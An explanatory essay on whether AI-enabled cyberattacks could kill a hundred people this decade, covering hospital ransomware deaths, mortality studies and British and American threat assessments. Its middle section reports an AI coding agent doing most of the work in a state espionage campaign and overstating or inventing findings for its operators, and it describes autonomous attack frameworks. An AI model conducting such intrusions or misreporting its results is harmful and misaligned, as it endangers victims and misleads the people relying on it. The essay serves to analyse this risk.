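# Could AI-enabled cyberattacks kill a hundred people this decade?

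## Why cyberattacks have killed so few people

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, damage or disable computers, usually over a network. Such attacks have closed emergency departments, exposed the records of millions of people and, in Ukraine, cut off electricity. Yet no known cyberattack has killed anywhere near a hundred people, and investigators have tied very few deaths to cyberattacks at all. Attackers can now use artificial intelligence (AI), and the question is whether AI-enabled attacks could kill a hundred people before 2030.

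"This decade" here means through the end of 2029. Some people count 2030 as the decade's last year, which in December 2026 adds about a third to the time remaining. The deaths can also be counted in two ways. A single-incident count covers one attack or coordinated campaign, while a cumulative count adds up deaths over many separate attacks. A hundred deaths is much easier to reach on the cumulative count, because enough ordinary attacks could together kill that many even if each carried only a small risk to life.

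A cyberattack is AI-enabled in the weak sense if AI did any part of the work, such as polishing a phishing email, and in the strong sense if the harm would not have happened without AI. The distinction matters more as AI becomes an everyday tool, because almost every attack may soon be AI-enabled in the weak sense, including many that would have turned out the same without AI.

### From intrusion to death

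For a cyberattack to kill somebody, four things generally have to happen in order:

1. The attacker gains access to a computer system.
2. The attacker disrupts a service on which people depend, such as an emergency department or a power supply.
3. The backup for that service fails, or works too slowly.
4. Somebody comes to fatal harm before the service returns.

The chance of a death is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the steps before it. Breaking into twice as many hospitals therefore doubles the expected deaths only if the later steps remain as likely. Those later steps have mostly been unlikely, for several reasons.

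One reason is motive. Criminals want money, and they usually use ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays. A patient's death doesn't increase the ransom and may lead to a homicide investigation. Several gangs publicly promised to spare hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*. But this restraint is unreliable, because many offenders spread their software indiscriminately, and a hospital that urgently needs its systems is an attractive target for extortion. States mostly want secrets or leverage. A spy who crashes a system loses a source of information, and a government that has secretly gained access to a rival's power grid may prefer to hold that access as a threat rather than use it.

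Backups also help prevent deaths, because hospital staff can go back to paper and ambulances can go elsewhere. *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* (Teichmann, 2025), a legal and ethical review of attacks on hospitals, gives several examples. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware forced Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to cancel thousands of appointments and operations. Emergency departments in five areas temporarily could not take patients, so ambulances drove further. In 2021, an attack disrupted Ireland's health service for weeks, and staff went back to handling laboratory results manually. Frankfurt's university hospital had to rebuild its entire IT infrastructure after an attack in October 2023, but emergency plans prevented more serious consequences.

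Some outages are short, which people often cite as another reason for the low death toll, but several of those described here lasted weeks. The risk to a patient depends on how long they go without an adequate substitute, which may be an hour even when the computers stay down for a month.

Power stations and factories also often have safeguards that work independently of their operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers, pumps and valves. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, even if the controller has been hacked. Staff can also take over by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did within hours when hackers opened circuit breakers in 2015.

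### Rid's argument and the uncounted dead

Thomas Rid, the best-known sceptic about deadly cyberattacks, was a war studies scholar at King's College London when he published the book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* in 2013. Part of his argument is that code, unlike a bomb, carries no explosive. Reason's review, *Cyberwar Is Mostly Bunk*, explains that code can do physical damage only through machinery that will damage itself when its operation goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecked Iranian centrifuges this way and killed nobody.

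In a passage quoted in War on the Rocks, Rid called lethal cyberattacks "certainly possible" but said that no attack triggered by code had killed or even hurt anyone. In *Book Excerpt*, a passage of his book that the Asia Society published, he also argued that cyberattacks make some conflicts less violent. An air force can disable a radar station without bombing its crew, and a spy agency can copy files without sending somebody into danger to bribe or threaten an informant.

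Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that because cyberattacks are allegedly bloodless, scholars must think harder about how force, violence and lethality relate to one another. This dispute is about what counts as war, and even if Stone is entirely right, the number of people killed by cyberattacks is the same.

A harder objection for Rid is that hardly anybody counts the deaths cyberattacks cause indirectly. The term "code-triggered" fits a worm that makes a machine destroy itself, but it fits badly when a patient dies because the nearest hospital could not take her. In 2020 two members of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, in western Germany, asked how many cyberattacks on critical infrastructure there had delayed treatment or killed patients over five years. The state government replied in *Auf neuem Höchststand* (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2020) that it knew of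 no hospital case except the one at Düsseldorf, described below. It added that it kept no specific statistics, and that a full count would mean going through every cybercrime file by hand.

The "no" also covered only hospitals large enough to count legally as critical infrastructure, which by Teichmann's figures are some 5 to 10 per cent of German hospitals. A hospital in Neuss, in the same state, had shut down its entire IT system after an attack in 2016, and the government mentioned it only as a further example of an attack on the health sector. The lack of official reports of deaths is therefore weak evidence that no patients died, though none of this is evidence that any died unnoticed.

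### Düsseldorf, September 2020

The case that many newspapers reported as the first death from ransomware began on 10 September 2020, when computers failed at the University Hospital Düsseldorf. The intruders had probably got in months earlier, through a flaw in Citrix's remote-access software. The hospital said it had installed Citrix's fix as soon as the company released it in January, but by then the intruders had apparently already planted a loader, a small program they later used to bring in the ransomware DoppelPaymer. They encrypted 30 servers, and the hospital cancelled hundreds of operations and stopped accepting emergency patients.

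The attackers may have hit the Düsseldorf hospital by mistake. They had addressed their note to Heinrich Heine University, with which the hospital is affiliated, and had told the university to contact them but had not named a sum. When the Düsseldorf police contacted them and explained that the attack was putting patients in serious danger, the attackers handed over a decryption key and disappeared. To prosecutors, this suggested that the university had been the intended target.

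An attacker's change of heart offers little protection once the damage is done. Even with the key, decryption took nearly two weeks from 11 September, according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. The emergency department returned to regular operation only on 23 September.

On the night of 11 September, an ambulance crew was taking a 78-year-old woman to hospital with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can kill quickly if it bursts. Düsseldorf could not take her, so the crew drove her to Wuppertal. Her treatment started about an hour late, and she died. Early reports disagree about the journey. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) put Wuppertal roughly 60 kilometres away, while SecurityWeek gave the drive as about 32. Computer Weekly's *German authorities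 probe ransomware hospital death* reported that she died on the way, while CCDCOE reported that she died shortly after she arrived. These discrepancies mattered little, because the legal question was how ill she already was.

Prosecutors in Cologne opened an inquiry into negligent homicide, the crime of causing a death through carelessness. They were prepared to investigate the hospital's own IT staff as well as the hackers. To prove causation, they had to show that the patient died earlier than she would have without the attack. Even a few hours earlier would have been enough, according to a lawyer in a *WIRED* article that Schneier (2020) quotes at length in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*. The investigators had an autopsy, consulted doctors and reconstructed the night minute by minute. Markus Hartmann, the prosecutor in charge, concluded that the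 patient would have died whichever hospital had admitted her, and said that "the delay was of no relevance to the final outcome."

The prosecutors closed the homicide inquiry in November 2020 but continued to investigate the hacking. Christoph Hebbecker, a colleague of Hartmann's, told TechTarget that they had been unable to establish a causal link, which is a weaker claim than Hartmann's belief that the delay had made no difference. Either is enough to close a criminal case, but the difference matters when counting deaths, because an attack may have caused a death even if the evidence falls well short of criminal proof. Hartmann's medical finding is more informative, and it is a good reason to leave Düsseldorf off the list. But he warned that the same delay could have been decisive for a patient who was slightly less ill.

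### Springhill and Synnovis

There is a stronger case for attributing a death in Alabama to a cyberattack, though no court ever ruled on it. Ransomware struck Springhill Memorial Hospital in Mobile on 9 July 2019. A week later, Teiranni Kidd came in to have her labour induced. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2020) that her lawyers filed in the Circuit Court of Mobile County, nobody told her about the attack. The hospital had said publicly that its staff were still caring for patients safely.

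Nurses at Springhill normally followed each baby's heartbeat on a large screen at their station as well as in the delivery room. Kidd alleges that with the network down, the only trace was the paper strip at her bedside, so fewer people were watching. The trace looked normal for about 22 hours. At about 9:30 am on 17 July, the baby's heart rate began dipping repeatedly. By 10:29 it was too fast and varied too little, both possible signs of distress, and from 10:31 the strip has significant gaps. Nobody performed a caesarean section. Nicko Silar was born nearly an hour later with the umbilical cord round her neck and severe brain damage. She died on 16 April 2020.

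This case stands out because the obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell, said she would have delivered the baby by caesarean had she seen the monitor readout. She told the nurse manager this in a text message reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted in *A Death Due to Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021). "This was preventable," she wrote in another message. The defendants contested the suit. Springhill denied wrongdoing and said that any blame lay with Parnell, arguing that she had known which systems were down and had still judged the delivery safe (Associated Press, 2021). Parnell denied doing anything that harmed the child.

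A jury might have decided whether the missing screen changed the outcome. It would have needed less proof than a German criminal court, since an American civil claimant generally has to show only that something was more likely than not the cause. But Kidd's lawyers and the hospital settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial date, according to *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024). A month later, Kidd's lawyers told the court that Springhill had not paid. Rachel Rose, an attorney not involved in the case, told McGee that there may be other such deaths that never led to a lawsuit because causation is so hard to prove.

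The third case is a ransomware attack on 3 June 2024 against Synnovis, a supplier whose laboratories test blood for hospitals and family doctors, mainly in south-east London. The attack affected several hospital trusts and family doctors in six boroughs (NHS England, *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack*, 2024). Other laboratories helped out for about three months (NHS England, *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*). Hospitals still postponed more than 1,000 operations and delayed 1,100 cancer treatments, according to Vibe 107.6's *Patient's death linked to cyber attack on NHS, hospital trust says*.

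The death became public a year later, in June 2025, when King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that its investigators had identified "a number of contributing factors". One was a long wait for a blood test result, which the trust attributed to the attack. The Independent reported that the patient died as a result of the wait, which is more than the trust had said. The trust did not say how much each factor mattered or whether a prompt result would have saved the patient. Patient safety investigators look for problems to fix, and they can do this without deciding, as a court would, whether the attack caused the death. The trust has therefore acknowledged that the Synnovis attack contributed to a death, but this does not prove that the attack was decisive.

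### Proving one death and estimating many

In all these cases, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the attack. For a large group of patients, however, statisticians can estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had the attack not happened. They don't need to know which patients the attack killed.

The two approaches can give very different results. In an invented example, 2,000 seriously ill patients are in hospital during a wave of attacks, and 80 of them would have died anyway. With the computers down, 100 die, so the attacks have caused 20 excess deaths. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, and if the attacks saved nobody, the probability that the attacks killed any particular one of the 100 is 20%. That is far too low to win a civil case, let alone a criminal one. All 100 families could therefore sue and lose, even though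 the attacks caused 20 of the deaths.

More generally, if an attack multiplies the risk of death by R, it accounts for a fraction (R − 1)/R of the deaths that follow. In the example, R is 1.25 and the fraction is one fifth. The fraction exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2, so statistics alone could show that an attack "more likely than not" caused a patient's death only if it more than doubled the patient's risk. Otherwise, families need specific evidence, such as Parnell's text messages.

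Courts can sometimes attribute a death to a cyberattack when mortality statistics would not show it. Under the test in the Düsseldorf case, an attack that shortens a patient's life by a few hours has caused a death. A comparison of how many patients die within a month would miss this effect, because the patient would have died within the month anyway.

Excess deaths are also hard to estimate. If 80 deaths are expected, chance typically moves the number up or down by about nine, so 20 extra deaths would stand out, though not by much. At a single hospital that expects eight deaths, two extra ones would be indistinguishable from chance. Researchers therefore have to pool many attacks, as one study did using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They also have to decide whose deaths to include. McGee describes research on attacks in California between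 2014 and 2020, in which emergency visits fell at the hospitals under attack and rose temporarily at others nearby. The patients who stay may be sicker or healthier than usual, which distorts the comparison, and some of the people an attack kills may die in a hospital that wasn't attacked.

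## What AI has changed about cyberattacks

The attacks on Springhill and Düsseldorf took place before attackers had anything like today's AI models. Whether AI makes deaths from cyberattacks more likely depends on which steps between intrusion and death it makes easier. The easiest forecasts to check come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks to 2028, in November 2026.

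### The British forecasts

NCSC analysts use the same terms for fixed ranges of probability as other British intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%, and "unlikely" 25 to 35%.

The main forecast of 2024 was that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. The NCSC expected the uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it, to depend on the attacker's skill and on the stage of the attack:

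| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
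| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On this scale, "moderate uplift" is less than plain "uplift". Lateral movement means spreading from the first computer to others on the same network, and exfiltration means copying data out. The table ends with exfiltration and has no row for shutting down a service or damaging equipment, so nearly all of it concerns the first of the four steps towards a death.

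Much of the forecast was easy to get right, because the NCSC also said that attackers of every kind were already using AI. It thought AI would "likely contribute to the global ransomware threat", since more convincing phishing emails would let more criminals into networks where they could plant ransomware. That is plausible, but even a small contribution would make it true. The NCSC's incident totals can't show how much AI contributed, because they mix attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

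The forecast was less accurate about the technical stages. The NCSC expected AI to add little to lateral movement, and expected the more sophisticated uses to require good training data, which only well-resourced groups would have. By September 2025, within the forecast's two-year period, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using an ordinary commercial model to help it move through its victims' networks.

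In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as artificial general intelligence. It warned that a breakthrough could change how attackers write malware and exploit zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. Whether the assumption held depends on what counts as "transformative". But tests in 2026 showed that some of the abilities the NCSC had set aside arrived soon after the two-year forecast period ended, so the forecast is a poor guide to the rest of the decade.

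In May 2025 the NCSC said that AI would highly likely contribute most to cyberattacks by helping attackers find and exploit software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. Organisations that install fixes slowly would fall further behind, and the NCSC singled out poorly secured operational technology as exposed. But it judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled people would have to stay involved.

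In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC said it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their operations, Constantin reports. In June the agency had said that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The ransomware forecast concerns attacks that are AI-enabled in the weak sense, and it could come true without anyone being hurt.

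Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment estimates deaths. When Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched the annual review, he warned executives that they might have to explain why "food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on, businesses have gone under" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). To estimate deaths from such disruption, one has to estimate how often backups would fail and how many people would die as a result.

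### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation in September 2025 by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. People chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Software the group had built then ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, which mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by value. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

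Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the important steps, such as going from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and choosing which data to keep. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time in these examples was therefore between 1 and 14%.

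AI did a large share of the work, but the group might have broken into any one of these organisations without it. The group had state backing, its tools were mostly standard open-source ones, and its own people had built the software that directed Claude. The individual intrusions were therefore clearly AI-enabled only in the weak sense. The case that AI was essential is stronger for the scale of the campaign, because running 30 operations at once would otherwise have needed many more skilled people.

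Outsiders can't easily check this account, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the network addresses or file signatures that security companies usually share to help others find the same intruder. Anthropic also sells Claude and recommends it for defence, so it has an interest in how people see the episode. However, it notified the affected organisations and the authorities, and it reported unflattering details about its own product. Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some supposed discoveries were public information. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

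The NCSC's May 2025 forecast had held so far, since people were still involved in the attacks. But their role had become small, mostly giving the AI permission to proceed.

Even if every detail is right, the case is weak evidence about lethal sabotage. A spy only needs to copy data, and never has to disrupt a service, defeat a backup or harm anybody. A saboteur who wants to break machinery needs to know the particular plant, and often cannot rehearse. A false finding that delays a spy by ten minutes could make a saboteur's only attempt fail, although it could also cause damage that nobody intended. The case is relevant to sabotage in one way, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, and a state that holds such access can later use it for something other than spying.

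### The attacks of autumn 2026

Anthropic predicted that these techniques would spread, and within a year they had. They spread mainly through what American and British officials call agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion with little human input. An operator sets a goal, and the framework divides it into tasks, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Many of these frameworks began as tools for security testers.

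The best known, ARTEX, came out in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. GitHub, which hosted it, removed it on 8 October, but by then there were too many copies for the removal to matter much. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and testers.

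Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked the tool to another China-based group, Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. That is fewer than one in 20, but attackers can accept a low success rate when each attempt takes so little effort. These campaigns make Anthropic's earlier account more credible overall, although nobody outside the company can verify its details.

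On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency described the frameworks used in these attacks as fast, thorough in searching and inexpensive, helped by cheap and capable open models. But the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already obtain. They were also easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

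Only three weeks earlier, British officials had said that although software companies were finding far more flaws, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements can both be true, because attackers could be using AI to find old, unfixed weaknesses in more places while making little use so far of the newly discovered ones. That would be good news for organisations that keep their systems up to date. At other organisations, attackers can now find a forgotten password or an exposed server in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

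American agencies describe the same pattern. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had used AI in campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that ARTEX users had been active since August and that their targets included healthcare and energy. In the campaigns documented so far, The Hacker News notes, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. CISA, the American agency that protects civilian government networks and infrastructure, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" but did not separate attempts from break-ins. AI-assisted attacks have clearly become common, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell how much more often hospitals or utilities are losing their systems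 because of them.

AI models have improved even faster in laboratory tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, and the pace of progress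 surprised AISI.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same performance from the released versions. The network was also simulated, so the test did not show whether a model could harm patients or damage turbines. But the test is directly relevant to the NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, because a model can now break into a fairly well-defended network without a skilled person's help. People still pick the targets in real campaigns, but that takes no technical skill. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC responded by calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urging organisations to expose less to the internet.

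### What AI does for defenders

The same abilities also help people repair software. Horne said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. A British government trial called Project DROMOS used AI to search live government systems and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

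PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that researchers, with the help of AI, discovered two critical flaws in it that could in theory let an attacker control a web server without a password. Governments and companies worked on urgent updates in late October 2026. Even prompt updating can come too late: in Düsseldorf, the intruders had apparently planted their loader before the hospital could install the fix.

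The NCSC's annual review says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", provided that they invest, because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. But David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, since autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both could be right about different periods, but only about three years of the decade remain, and the short term may cover much of that time. A fix also helps a hospital only once somebody has installed it, which can be slow on old systems that must keep running.

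### Which steps AI makes easier

AI has helped attackers most with the first step, breaking into systems. Reconnaissance, phishing and the search for unfixed flaws all take less effort, and one operator can now attack many organisations at once. But deaths do not necessarily rise in proportion to intrusions. Suppose AI tripled the number of intrusions, but its tools were easy to detect, so defenders stopped twice as large a share before any disruption. The effect would depend on the share they stopped before. If that share rose from one third to two thirds, the share getting through would halve, and disruptive attacks would rise by half instead of tripling.

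The second step is disrupting a service. Ransomware can disrupt a hospital just by reaching the computers its staff depend on, so moving through the network faster helps attackers directly, and an intruder who gains control within three hours leaves defenders little time to react. Damaging a power station or a chemical plant takes knowledge of its equipment and safeguards, and the spying campaigns of 2025 and 2026 give little evidence on whether AI can supply that knowledge.

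AI could weaken backups that depend on other organizations' systems, though it doesn't take away a hospital's paper charts or a boiler's relief valve. Ambulance diversion, for example, works only while another hospital nearby can take patients. An attacker who can run many operations in parallel has a better chance of closing several hospitals in a region on the same night, on purpose or by accident. Simultaneous closures matter more for the single-incident count than for the cumulative one, because one campaign can do much more harm than the same number of attacks spread over a year. Whether a patient then dies depends on how ill they are and how long they wait, and an attacker's AI affects only the wait, by prolonging the outage.

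AI's effect on motive is the hardest to judge. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. AI can still change who attacks without changing what any attacker wants. So far the people with the skill to close a hospital or a power station have mostly been criminals and state employees, who had reasons not to kill. If AI supplies the skill, somebody who wants to kill no longer has to acquire it. Attackers who don't want to kill may also run more operations with less attention to each, and so hit more hospitals by mistake, as the Düsseldorf gang apparently did.

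## Whether attacks on hospitals could cause a hundred deaths

A cyberattack is more likely to kill people in a hospital than almost anywhere else, because many patients are already dangerously ill and staff rely on computers to treat them. Researchers have used American insurance records to estimate how many patients die because of cyberattacks on hospitals, and we can use their estimate to calculate roughly how many hospitals an attacker would have to disrupt to kill a hundred people.

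### How an outage harms patients

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries and 184 Reddit posts by patients and staff. Many of the harms it lists begin with missing information. Doctors can't see old scans or a patient's list of medicines. If staff miss an allergy on admission, they are unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Blood tests take longer, and one Reddit post described a four-hour delay for a troponin test, which helps doctors diagnose heart attacks. Nurses can no longer watch patients' monitors from a distance, so they may notice a crisis late, as Kidd's lawyers alleged happened at Springhill.

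Cancelled treatment usually causes harm more slowly. At one cancer service, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell by 63% at first. A gap in radiotherapy gives tumour cells time to grow back, and somebody who dies of cancer a year later because of such a gap won't appear in any count of deaths during the attack.

Ambulance diversion adds travel time, which matters most for strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries. In the United States, the nearest working hospital was four to seven times as far from rural hospitals under attack as from urban ones.

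Straw and colleagues' list doesn't show how often any of these harms occurs. Hospitals' incident reports don't either, because staff usually file them on computers that the attack has disabled.

Less treatment doesn't always mean more deaths, however. *Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay that they later revised, cites research suggesting that American hospitals often overtreat patients. For example, heart patients admitted while senior cardiologists were away at national meetings received less intensive treatment but were no more likely to die. But nurses' strikes in New York did increase deaths, so it was not obvious in advance whether a ransomware attack would too.

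### The Medicare study

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the published version of that paper. The researchers built a database of ransomware attacks from breach reports, news coverage and a security company's records, and linked it to Medicare claims. In the working paper, the database covered 374 attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021, of which 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals.

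The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. The mortality result concerns patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, so the hospitals' response to the attack couldn't affect which of them were admitted, whereas it could for patients who arrived later.

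Even so, the researchers couldn't simply compare them with earlier patients. Somebody who stays three weeks is much more likely to be in hospital on a given day than somebody who stays one night, so the people in hospital when an attack begins are sicker than average. The study deals with this by subtracting the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

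Here A₁ is the death rate among patients in the attacked hospitals when the attack began, and A₀ is the rate among patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stays had already ended. C₁ and C₀ are the same two rates at control hospitals. The researchers used two sets of controls: similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. They also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients.

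Neprash and colleagues estimate in their appendix that the attack raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points with the first set of controls and 1.40 with the second. These are increases of 34% and 38% over the average death rate of about 3.7%. The standard errors are 0.44 and 0.45, which give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

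The two comparisons cover 278,301 and 1,438,350 admissions, but only a small fraction of these patients were in an attacked hospital at the crucial moment. Straw and colleagues report that the published paper estimates 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month. Dividing these deaths by the increases in the death rate gives about 5,400 exposed patients. SecureWorld (2024) reported an earlier estimate of 42 to 67 deaths.

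The result holds up fairly well. Adjusting for patients' characteristics barely changes it. None of the ten hospital characteristics the researchers tested, including the previous week's death rate, predicted when an attack would happen. Without the two largest attacks, on the hospital chains Universal Health Services and Hackensack, the increases are 1.15 and 1.26 points, but the first is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

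A more serious problem is that the working paper found no significant increase in deaths within 30 days, a measure that includes deaths after patients leave hospital. One possible reason is that the attacks killed people who would have died within weeks anyway. Another is that they delayed discharges, so some patients died in hospital instead of at home or in a hospice. In that case, the attacks caused fewer deaths than the hospital figures suggest. Or the 30-day estimates may be too imprecise to show an effect. The estimated increases were 0.17 and 0.29 points, with standard errors of about 0.5, so they are compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the in-hospital increase.

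### WannaCry and other studies that found no increase

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared 34 infected hospital trusts with others in England. The infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients during the week of the attack and cancelled 50% more outpatient appointments. Deaths did not increase.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers counted only deaths in emergency departments. The American study found its increase among patients who had already been admitted, and most deaths among those patients would occur on a ward or in intensive care. WannaCry was also unusually brief, since a security researcher stopped it from spreading on the first evening. The confidence interval extends to 0.1 extra deaths per infected trust per day, or about 24 deaths across 34 trusts over seven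 days.

Another study of English hospitals, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found the opposite. Hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. If the index average is 100, as is usual, that means about 7% more deaths over the year. The attack can't be the main reason, because a one-week disruption would have to cause nearly four extra weeks' worth of deaths. The hospitals that WannaCry reached probably already differed from the rest, perhaps because they had older equipment or less money.

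Straw and colleagues also describe a study of an American trauma hospital that found no difference in mortality between years with and without a ransomware attack. Averaging over a year would hide all but a very large effect. None of these studies contradicts the Medicare result, because none could have reliably detected an effect of that size.

### Crowding at neighbouring hospitals

On 1 May 2021 ransomware hit a health system in San Diego with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds, which handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments nearby that belonged to another system:

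| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of patients who gave up waiting more than doubled. But stroke patients didn't wait longer for a brain scan. Their median wait was 19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it. The staff seem to have protected the most urgent cases to the detriment of the others. The study had no control hospitals, so some of the change may have had other causes.

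Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one under attack. Among patients whose cardiac arrest happened outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The lower figure could be just one survivor among 22 patients, so this result alone can't support an estimate of deaths across a region.

The San Diego attack was large. *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* reports that across California between 2014 and 2020, emergency visits at hospitals near the targeted ones rose by at most 7.1%, in the third week, and admissions at these nearby hospitals did not change significantly.

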